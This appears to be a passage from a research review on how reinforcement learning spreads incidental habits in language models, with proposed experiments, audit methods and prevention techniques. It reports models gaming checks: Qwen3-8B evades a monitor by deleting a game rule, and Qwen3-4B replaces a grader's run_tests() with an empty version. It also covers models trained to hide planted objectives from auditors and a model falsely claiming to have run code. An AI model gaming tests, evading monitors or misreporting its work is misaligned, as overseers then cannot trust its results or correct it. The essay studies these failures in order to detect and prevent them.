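If triangles mark hard problems, which the model solves with probability $p = 0.1$, each right answer has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one −0.33. If they mark easy problems, with $p = 0.9$, the advantages are 0.33 and −3. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes larger advantages on very easy and very hard prompts as a bias of GRPO. The rarer kind of answer does get a larger advantage on those prompts, but the average size of the advantage across all answers is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.6 in both of these cases and peaks at 1 when the model succeeds half the time.

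Easy problems also produce many groups with no errors. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that groups with constant rewards have zero advantages. With eight responses per group, about 43% of groups have no errors at a success rate of 90%, but fewer than 1% do at a success rate of 50%.

Success rates therefore affect how much the model learns while a triangle is present, and whether it learns mainly from rare successes or rare mistakes. This is quite unlike conditioning in animals. Rare successes get the largest positive advantages, so these advantages would occur alongside a triangle that usually accompanies failure.

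A triangle that marks easy problems could still affect confidence indirectly. If the developer penalizes long responses, the model can get more reward by skipping its checks whenever a triangle is present. It might learn to do this by treating the triangle as evidence that it is succeeding, which could also make it sound more confident when a triangle appears in a question about travel. This possibility follows from how the algorithm works, but it needs a direct test.

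A critic that shares weights with the policy creates a more Pavlovian route. Developers can save memory by giving PPO's critic the same layers as the policy and only a small output of its own. Training then minimizes a combined loss such as

$$L = L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) + c\,\big(V_w(h_\theta(x)) - R\big)^2,$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is what the shared layers compute from the prompt, $V_w$ is the critic's prediction, $R$ is the reward and $c$ sets how much the critic's error counts. Suppose every response earns 1 when there is a triangle and 0 when there isn't. A critic that always predicts 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 each time, and training reduces the error partly by changing how the shared layers represent the triangle.

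The policy uses those layers too, so its behavior could change even though every response earned the same reward. But the critic might store its prediction in a part of the activations that the policy doesn't use. The critic would also learn little from the triangle if the wording of the problem already predicted the reward, as in Kamin's blocking experiments.

Finally, a model can associate a symbol with reward if the text shows the points the symbol earns. This association may last only until the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning could make it permanent if using the printed points helped the model score higher later in the game.

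### The rewarded emoji outside the maze

Han and colleagues' maze is the closest existing experiment to pairing a neutral symbol with reward, although the emoji also indicated which move would be rewarded. Han expected trained models to treat the rewarded emoji as a goal, and wrote some of the questions about sentiment with this in mind. The answers were unclear, and Han left the analysis out of the paper. Han now considers it a null result and doubts that the models like the emoji outside the maze, but says the team did not study the question rigorously.

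This null result is some evidence that reward does not readily give symbols a lasting appeal, because the training was strong enough to make models seek the emoji in the maze. Jiang and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, because a word that training had favored did not raise activity on the value axis when it appeared in the user's message.

But the questions measured how models talked about the emoji, which is a poor guide to whether the emoji had acquired value. A model might describe a ruler emoji in neutral terms and still pick the option with a ruler beside it slightly more often. Nobody has reported testing whether the maze-trained models do this.

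### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The evidence that an arbitrary cue can trigger a response is much stronger. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Olmo-3-7B that had learned only to predict text. The model solved 42% of MATH-500 problems without help. When the researchers supplied the first two tokens of its answer, a period with a blank line and then "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%.

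"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of the model's pretraining, which could explain why starting a response with it helps the model solve problems. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of 10 billion tokens from that stage and repeated the training. When made to begin with "Chicken", the new model solved 37.2% of the problems, while a model trained on the unedited text solved 2.4%. The new model solved 38.3% when made to begin with "Okay".

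The effect also appeared when the phrase was in the prompt, where a triangle would be. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy, compared with 6% before the edit. "Think step by step" gave 15% in the model trained on the edited text.

Wang and colleagues compare their cues to Pavlov's bell. The comparison fits the response that the cues trigger, but it doesn't extend to value. The new model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food in other contexts, and the training text contained no rewards. The researchers also didn't give the model a choice between chicken and something else.

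Other results in the study suggest that the effects of these cues depend on quite specific circumstances. A word with a general positive value should have had more uniform effects. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of an answer gave 69% to 71% accuracy, but inserting it at the third to sixth gave only 23% to 30%, below the 38% without any cue. Small differences in form also mattered. Beginning with "Okay" and a comma made Olmo comply with more harmful requests, while beginning with the period, blank line and "Okay" made its refusals more selective.

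Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65. This fits the view that reward strengthens whatever accompanies success, but the opening leads to more correct answers, so it is not an incidental cue.

### Formats that control behavior

Commercial models have picked up cues of this kind without anyone planning it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It rejected the sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but in none of the 20 attempts for either "2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?".

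Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to the way developers assemble training data from separate collections, each for its own purpose. Any feature that is common in one collection and rare in the others can become a cue for the behavior taught by that collection. The researchers could trace some of Tülu 3's cues to their source because its developers have released the training data.

One of Tülu 3's mathematics training collections contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. 65% of the collection's responses use a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run this tool, so it sometimes makes up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the tool 50% more often and got fewer problems right.

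In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data extraction task. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average, often answering in a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The change of style had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on the same data.

Murray and colleagues also changed the training data to show that such a cue can affect a model's behavior. About 250 training examples corrected false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the false claims from training, or adding true ones with correct answers, made this error less common.

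These studies strongly show that incidental cues affect behavior, but the cue always triggers something that training had paired with it. LaTeX triggers the algebra tool, and a question about an inventor triggers a denial. The evidence also concerns supervised data. Murray and colleagues measured three cues after each of Tülu 3's later training stages and found that DPO and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the cues' effects, but did not remove them. They could not predict whether an effect would strengthen or weaken.

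In the lightning rod experiment, putting another exchange before the question reduced the false denials, even when that exchange was an example of a denial. A cue can therefore lose much of its effect just because the surrounding text is different, so if a transfer test showed no effect on travel advice, that would not prove the cue had no influence at all.

### Conditioning within a conversation

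Models can also connect a cue with an outcome without any change to their weights. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 300 tests of what they call implicit memory, including 100 modeled on classical conditioning. In the conditioning tests, a cue and an outcome occur together over four turns of conversation. For example, a tool might fail whenever a certain keyword appears. After two unrelated turns, the cue returns. The model passes if its first action shows that it has adapted, perhaps by switching to another tool.

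Qin and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and none passed more than 66% of the full set of tests. The set also includes tests of learned procedures and priming, so this figure doesn't measure conditioning alone. Models did much better when they had to develop a preference (75.0%) than when they had to hold back a response (17.6%). If bad outcomes readily gave cues a negative value, models should have been better at holding back.

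Even success on these tests would not show that the cue had acquired value. The tool's failures are in the conversation, so a model can infer that the tool is unreliable and avoid it for that reason. The cue also reappears in the same kind of situation as before. A test of conditioned value would use the keyword in a conversation about something else, where the tool's past failures are irrelevant.

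### An experiment that could decide

None of the existing studies pairs a neutral cue with reward and then offers it in an unrelated choice, so the central question remains open. An experiment could do this with two symbols, A and B, shown with arithmetic prompts. A would accompany more reward than B, but the same responses would be correct under both. A would be a triangle and B a circle in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half. Before this training, the researchers would check that the model had no strong preference between the shapes.

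Several kinds of training would help identify the cause of any effect:

| Training | What accompanies A more than B | What a preference for A would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A bonus for every response | Chance or a mistake in the code, because the bonus cancels |
| GRPO | Problems the model usually solves | The policy has connected the symbol with success |
| PPO, separate critic | A bonus for every response | Noise in the updates while the critic is still learning |
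| PPO, shared critic | A bonus for every response | The critic's predictions have affected the policy |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct responses to easier problems | The effect doesn't require reward |

The supervised runs would use correct responses saved from the GRPO runs on easy and hard problems, with equal numbers for each symbol. This control is essential because *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that the maze effects largely persisted without reinforcement learning. Another version of the shared-critic runs could remove the policy's part of the loss, so that the model learned only to predict reward. Any consistent preference for A would then have to come from learning to predict reward, since training would not have reinforced any response.

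After training, the model would choose between pairs of hotels, file names or essay topics, with A beside one option and B beside the other. Researchers would swap the symbols between options to cancel out the appeal of the options themselves. They could also give the model two new commands, one that makes A appear and one that makes B appear, and see which it comes to use. This would be the closest equivalent of the rats' nose-poking task.

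Another set of tests would place A, B or no symbol above ordinary requests and measure confidence, backtracking and refusals. Jhaveri and colleagues note that steering along Han and colleagues' axis moves these three measures "in lockstep". *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* notes that a model can stop expressing frustration while the rest of its behavior stays the same, which is a reason to measure all three. If only one changed, a learned habit would be the more likely explanation.

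The arithmetic prompts should vary in format. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes how a repeated phrase or a fixed system prompt can lead a model to learn a behavior only when that phrase or prompt is present. If every training prompt had the same layout, the effect of A might appear only in that layout, and the travel tests would miss it. Testing a few choices in the training format would show whether this had happened.

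Finally, the researchers would reverse the reward by giving B the advantages that A had, then train the same models further and test them again. A value that came from reward should move to B, but a habit such as writing tersely should not if the problems required the same responses under both symbols.

The four accounts make different predictions about these tests:

| Test | General sense of good and bad | Strengthened habits | Persona | Little spillover |
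|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated choice between A and B | Prefers A, if the symbol itself gains value | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Ordinary requests with A | More confidence, less backtracking and fewer refusals | Only habits learned alongside A | Same character as with B | No change |
| Ordinary requests with no symbol | Possibly a smaller shift in all three measures | Habits that earned reward under both symbols | The new character's habits | No change |
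| Supervised training on the same responses | Similar effects, if the model learns the same goal | Similar effects | Similar effects | Little change, because the responses are the model's own |
| Reversal of the reward | Effects of A move to B | No change unless the rewarded responses differ | No change unless the symbols mark different characters | No change |

The unrelated choice is the most informative test because only one account predicts a preference, though it doesn't require one. The maze axis seems to represent how well the model is doing, so A might make a model more confident without making it choose options beside A. That result would favor a learned sign of success over conditioned value. If models preferred A only in the shared-critic runs, that would mean cues can gain value in language models, but not through GRPO.

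### How many choices and how many runs

A small preference would take many choices to detect. Suppose the model picks the marked option 50% of the time in one arm of the experiment and 55% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50 + 0.55\times0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

choices. A model can make that many choices cheaply, but the formula assumes they are independent. Choices by the same trained model are not, because they all depend on what happened in one training run. A single run per arm could show reliably that two models differ without showing that the kind of training made the difference.

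The training run is therefore the true unit of replication. Runs can differ a great deal, as Golechha and colleagues' two runs with the smaller Olmo model did. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and the model makes $m$ choices after each, the number of runs needed per arm is about

$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma^2 + 0.25/m)}{0.05^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the experiment would need 17 runs in each arm at 1,560 choices per run, or 24 runs at 200 choices per run. The second design would reduce the total number of choices in each arm from about 26,500 to 4,800. Adding runs increases statistical power far more than adding choices per run, but it also costs more. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but a null result in them might not hold for larger ones.

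### Williams's tests for valence

Williams proposes tests of whether the internal directions that researchers have already found play the role of valence. In the reward-learning test, which uses emoji as cues, a model with no maze training explores the maze without receiving any reward or feedback in the text. After each move, the researchers steer the model along Han and colleagues' axis: strongly upward for the emoji that would have earned points, strongly downward for the one that would have lost them, and slightly downward for the neutral one. They then stop steering and check whether the model has learned, within the conversation, to seek the first emoji and avoid the second.

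If it has, the axis can work as an internal reward signal. Williams suggests reversing the steering afterward to see whether the model's preference also reverses, and using random directions as a control. Another test would be to suppress the axis while a model learns from ordinary written feedback. Worse learning would suggest that the model normally relies on the axis.

A positive result would still have two explanations. Steering upward might make a move rewarding, or it might make the model believe the move was correct, much as reading "That's right" would. Models can learn from such remarks without finding them pleasant.

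The same design could test a trained cue. Researchers would display symbol A after certain moves and symbol B after others, instead of steering the model. If the model learned to repeat the moves that produced A, the symbol would itself be acting as a reward.

Williams's ambiguity test draws on research into mood. Animals that have learned to approach one signal for a reward and avoid another tend to treat an in-between signal like the one they avoid when they are in a negative state. For a language model, researchers would collect ambiguous texts that it interprets positively about half the time, then steer it along a candidate direction with increasing strength. If the direction works like a mood, steering upward should produce more positive interpretations and steering downward fewer. Placing A or B above the same texts would show whether a cue can have this effect without steering.

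Williams points out that a model could pass this test by playing a gloomy character, since its training text describes how gloomy people interpret things. Unpleasant emotions also don't always make people pessimistic. In one study, frightened participants made pessimistic judgments, but angry ones made optimistic judgments.

The painkiller test is a more direct test of whether a model acts to change its own state. The model can press three buttons without knowing what they do. One steers it upward along the candidate direction, one steers it downward, and one does nothing. If the direction has valence, the model should return to the upward button, and more often when it starts from a low state. Williams proposes that the model choose without writing anything between presses, so that it cannot judge its state from the tone of its own text.

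## How to find spillover in a real training run

A developer who has just trained a commercial model usually doesn't know which incidental cues accompanied reward, or which unrelated behaviors to check. OpenAI looked for goblins only because a researcher had come across a few and asked it to. A more systematic audit would begin before training and end by tracing any new behavior to its source.

### Scoring matched responses before training

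The check that takes the least compute requires no training. An auditor changes one incidental feature of a response, such as a word or a list format, and scores both versions with the reward that the run will use. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses rewrites of this kind to raise or lower one attribute of a response at a time. If the auditor doesn't know which features to try, a language model can suggest some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, filtered them using altered responses, and identified six likely biases.

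A cue in the prompt requires four scores, because the auditor needs to know whether the cue changes which response the reward favors. For example:

| | Terse response | Chatty response |
|---|---|---|
| No triangle | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Triangle | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The triangle raises the average score from 0.5 to 1.2, which GRPO cancels out, but it also changes which response scores higher. The terse response scores 0.2 higher without the triangle and the chatty one scores 0.2 higher with it, so training would teach the model to be chatty when it sees a triangle.

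Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, explain why the auditor should compare scores only within a prompt. Most reward models learn which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't affect their training. Scores under different prompts may therefore not be comparable. The researchers tested one reward model on prompts that differed only in race or gender. It gave the same response a higher score under white and male prompts, and the difference was larger for responses written under those prompts. Only the increase in the difference would affect GRPO training.

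Matched rewrites can miss features that merely accompany success, such as the word "Certainly" if the model tends to write it when it has found the right method. The auditor should also compare the model's own responses to the same prompt with and without the feature, as OpenAI did for goblins. Neither comparison measures how far a habit will spread.

### Following behavior through training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor can ask each checkpoint the same questions with and without the training prompt or cue. Murray and colleagues measure a cue's effect by how much the model's behavior changes when the cue is added. For example, they translated short English questions into Malay and counted how many more short answers Tülu 3 gave to the Malay versions. They also compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. All three picked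 up the unintended patterns, the smallest most consistently.

Measuring changes in percentage points can hide spillover. Suppose the share of responses that mention goblins rises from 1% to 10% with a playful prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The habit looks confined to the prompt because the rise is 9 percentage points with it and only 0.09 without it, but the rate has risen tenfold in both cases. The difference in points shows how much more often users will see the habit, while the ratio is a better sign of whether the learning was tied to the prompt.

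An auditor should test the model with several system prompts, because an audit that used only a protective one could miss much of a change. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a version of Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them when tested without a system prompt, but only 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse. The original model accepted none in either condition. Murray and colleagues also found far fewer failures in Claude models when they included Anthropic's published system prompts.

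A series of checkpoints shows when a habit grew but not why. To test whether a particular reward caused it, a developer could start a second run from the same checkpoint and leave out that reward. Repeating both runs would help rule out chance.

### Comparing the finished model with the original

After training, the auditor can compare the two models on prompts unrelated to the training. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

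One comparison was between a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and the original model. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The fine-tuned model's responses were also shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

The method failed to find the planted behavior in another model, which other researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its responses to the test prompts. The comparison did show that its answers had become shorter and less detailed. Kempf and colleagues treat these changes as side effects, but side effects like these are what a spillover audit is meant to find.

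To look for conditioned value, the auditor would add the training cues to half of the unrelated prompts. If a change appeared only in prompts with a cue, the auditor would then run a test such as the unrelated choice between two symbols.

### How many responses a rare habit needs

A thousand prompts are enough to find common changes but not rare ones. To detect a rise in a habit from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, the auditor needs about

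$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

responses from each model. As in the earlier calculation for choices between symbols, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% then takes about 23,500 responses per model.

This assumes that the auditor chose the word in advance. An auditor who screens 10,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 500 false alarms even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 10,000 words, the correction raises $z_\alpha$ to about 4.56.

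| Change in the habit | One chosen word | 10,000 words screened |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 8,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 88,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 877,000 |

Screening 10,000 words takes less than four times as many responses as testing one, but testing for a habit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. A shortlist helps somewhat, since testing ten words for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 40,000 responses. The features that the reward favored before training would make a good shortlist. If the auditor picks the words by looking at the responses, the auditor needs new responses for the test.

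Rates this low are realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks in particular contexts, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. On other prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of responses on average, compared with 0.02% for models without the training. Detecting that difference for one chosen quirk would take roughly 8,700 responses per model. A sample of 1,000 responses from a trained model would have about a 25% chance of not containing the quirk at all.

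These calculations treat each response as independent, so it is better to use many different prompts than to sample many responses to a few.

### Habits that ordinary prompts don't bring out

A model may have a tendency that appears only in situations the auditor hasn't thought of. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training the model a little further on obvious examples of the suspected behavior. The training can change only a small fraction of the model's weights or, in larger models, a small fraction of a LoRA adapter's weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behavior more easily than one that doesn't.

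They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this behavior. When they trained only 5% of an adapter, it reached 64% of the level it reached when they trained the whole adapter. Two behaviors that the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. When they trained the whole adapter, the model learned all three, and the difference between the known behavior and the other two disappeared.

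An auditor could give this same extra training to the models from before and after reinforcement learning. If only the later model picked up a habit easily, reinforcement learning would be a likely source of the tendency. But the auditor has to suspect the habit first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Traces in the activations

Training can also leave traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models from before and after narrow training. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated these averages into words. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and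 "kitty".

An AI agent received these activation results and could also ask the models up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Reinforcement learning that covers many kinds of tasks may not leave such clear traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. When they mixed one unrelated text with each training text, no agent's descriptions of the training averaged more than 2 out of 5. The absence of a clear trace after a large commercial run would therefore mean little, though finding one is informative.

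The auditor can also measure movement along a direction chosen in advance, such as Han and colleagues' maze axis or a persona direction. This movement is the displacement $\Delta(x)$ defined earlier, and the auditor measures it on unrelated prompts with and without the training cues.

### When a shift is a false alarm

A displacement can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Suppose $\Delta(x)$ averages 0.02 over 10,000 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.005, so the average is four standard errors from zero, but it is only 4% of the standard deviation between prompts. Since almost any training moves activations a little in many directions, the auditor should check whether activations moved further along the chosen axis than along others.

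Even a large displacement might not affect behavior. The auditor can test this by removing the displacement as the model runs:

$$\tilde h(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - \Delta(x)\,\hat v.$$

If the model had become more confident and this intervention returned its confidence to the earlier level, the displacement probably contributed to the change. If the intervention did not change its confidence, the displacement was probably not necessary for the increase. Minder and colleagues used this method on the traces they had found. Removing a trace made the models worse at predicting their training texts and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive, apparently because training had changed its activations so much.

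Writing style can also be mistaken for valence. If a model has learned to write cheerfully, its own cheerful words become part of its input as it continues, which could move it along the axis even if training did not change how it registers success. Giving both models identical text avoids this problem.

Judges who read the responses can make a similar mistake if they take tidier writing for greater confidence. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that mixing general chat data into training changed how models formatted their reasoning on unrelated mathematics problems. For one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

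A cue might also affect behavior only because training has made it more noticeable. OpenAI describes this problem in research on whether models seek reward. If a model learns from documents that a grader prefers a certain coding style and then uses that style, the documents may only have made the style more noticeable. OpenAI addresses this by making the model choose between the grader's preference and someone else's. Similarly, an audit of a triangle's effect on behavior could compare it with the effect of a circle that appeared equally often in training but was paired with success less often.

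### Tracing a behavior to its data

An auditor who finds a new behavior may be able to explain it using the training data. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, and a tracing tool, TURF.

SURF starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as a topic or a way of phrasing a question. A judge scores the responses from 0 to 100, and the next round favors features that appeared in the worst failures. After up to 20 rounds, the search returns its most successful prompts. In a search for unjustified contradictions, 52% of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users would encounter them.

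TURF works backward from a failure:

1. A language model lists features of the failed response without knowing what was wrong with it. This discourages vague descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. Another judge, who knows what was wrong, picks the features most responsible.
3. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of responses in the training data.
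4. It counts which kinds of prompt those responses answered. The likely trigger is the feature of the failed prompt with the highest count.

For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used elaborate language. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

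A high count is only a correlation, and a feature that is common throughout the data could have a high count by chance. Retraining without the suspected examples is a stronger test. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When Murray and colleagues trained models on data without the phrase, the models never used it.

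TURF searches supervised examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the responses during training. To trace a rewarded habit, a developer would have to save those responses with their advantages. The developer could then add up the advantages of the responses that show the habit after a given kind of prompt, instead of counting those responses, to see whether training had reinforced the habit there.

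### How well auditors find planted habits

Researchers can plant hidden habits in models to test whether auditors find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others, 2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat such tests many times. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right.

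| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many openings that the model's answers had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong thing. Tools that examine activations helped with some models, but the best tools used only text. *Pando* (2026) tested 720 models with known decision rules. It also found that when the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking questions worked at least as well as examining activations.

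Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Across the tools in *AuditBench*, the success rate averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and found large differences even between models that showed a quirk about equally often. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had built it into a normal stage of training. The lower figure is probably a better guide to real training runs.

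In a more recent test, Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. The auditor found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. Examining activations and steering toward honesty both helped with racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Without these tools, the auditor did best when a model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

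Success rates for accidental spillover could be higher than in these benchmarks because, unlike the *AuditBench* models, a model that mentions goblins has not learned to hide the habit. They could also be lower, because nobody can tell the auditor which guess is right. The benchmarks also planted behaviors using example responses, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they don't show how well auditors would find habits that came from reinforcement learning.

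## How to prevent or contain spillover

A developer can change what earns reward, limit how much training changes the model, change what the rewarded behavior implies about the model's character, or alter the model's activations during training. Changing what earns reward requires the fewest assumptions about what causes spillover, and altering activations requires the most.

### Removing the unwanted reward

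OpenAI stopped rewarding goblins after tracing them to a reward signal. This kind of fix should help under all four accounts, because a removed reward can't strengthen a habit, a character or a sense of success. But developers usually know only part of what a reward favors, and penalizing that part can push the model toward the rest.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to answer questions such as what color a banana is. It earned 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 extra for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". A monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". Without a penalty, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, it consistently used "indeed".

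The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B learned to cheat at a number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, which the monitor missed. After training with a penalty, the model never replaced the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

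### Varying cues independently of reward

An incidental cue, such as a triangle in the margin, may affect a model only because of what tends to accompany it. Suppose triangles mostly appear on problems where short answers succeed. The developer can break this link by putting a triangle on a random half of all problems. Short answers then succeed equally often with and without a triangle, so training doesn't reward the model for treating the two kinds of problem differently.

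Random placement is not enough if the triangle changes the reward model's scores. In the earlier example, the triangle made a chatty response score higher than a terse one. If the developer hid the triangle from the reward model, the terse response would score higher on every page, and the language model would no longer learn to be chatty when it sees a triangle.

The evidence for varying cues comes from supervised training, including Murray and colleagues' success in reducing false denials by adding true claims. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) show why the cue itself has to vary. They trained models on reckless advice under one fixed system prompt and on harmless advice under many other prompts. A larger and more varied set of harmless examples helped the models keep a useful habit they were meant to learn, but the fixed prompt still brought out misaligned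 answers because it had always accompanied reckless advice.

Varying a cue during training helps if the cue has gained value or come to trigger a habit. It doesn't address a general change in the model's state or character, and it could even help a rewarded habit spread. If OpenAI had rewarded mentions of goblins under every personality, nothing in that training would have limited them to the Nerdy one.

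### Filtering outputs before reuse

Filtering the model's outputs before using them as training examples matters most if reward strengthens incidental habits, because training on those outputs can teach a habit again after the reward is removed. The filter has to be thorough, since even a small share of bad examples can affect the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures in which only 5% of the examples contained insecure code. The models still gave misaligned answers when prompted to answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

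### Holding behavior steady under other prompts

A developer who can't find every unwanted reward can instead limit how much the model changes. An ordinary KL penalty does this under the training prompt, so it also discourages the changes the developer wants. Persona-preserving regularization, which *The Persona Hierarchy Model* introduces, applies the penalty under a different prompt. For reinforcement learning, the quantity to minimize is

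$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss under the training system prompt $s_{\text{train}}$. The second term, weighted by $w$, penalizes the model when its next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model $\pi_0$. This penalty is computed on the same kinds of request under the default prompt $s_0$, which has no added system prompt.

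The order of the two models in the divergence matters. Suppose the original model would use some exploit once in 10,000 responses and the trained model uses it half the time. With the trained model first, as here, the divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.0001} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9999} \approx 3.9.$$

It would be about 0.7 with the original model first. The penalty is therefore large for behavior that the original model hardly ever produced, such as a newly discovered way to cheat.

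The researchers tested the method in their reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had learned to cheat on coding problems. The grader called run_tests(), and the model could write its own version. An empty version earned the same reward as a correct solution. They then tested each trained model with the training prompt, no system prompt, a generic helpful-assistant prompt and a prompt that forbade cheating.

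| Training | Reward hacking, range over four prompts | Accuracy, average over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The reduction in cheating is far too large to be chance. The accuracy figures are less certain, because GRPO's whole gain is about seven of the 150 test problems, and under some prompts the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was more than 5 percentage points.

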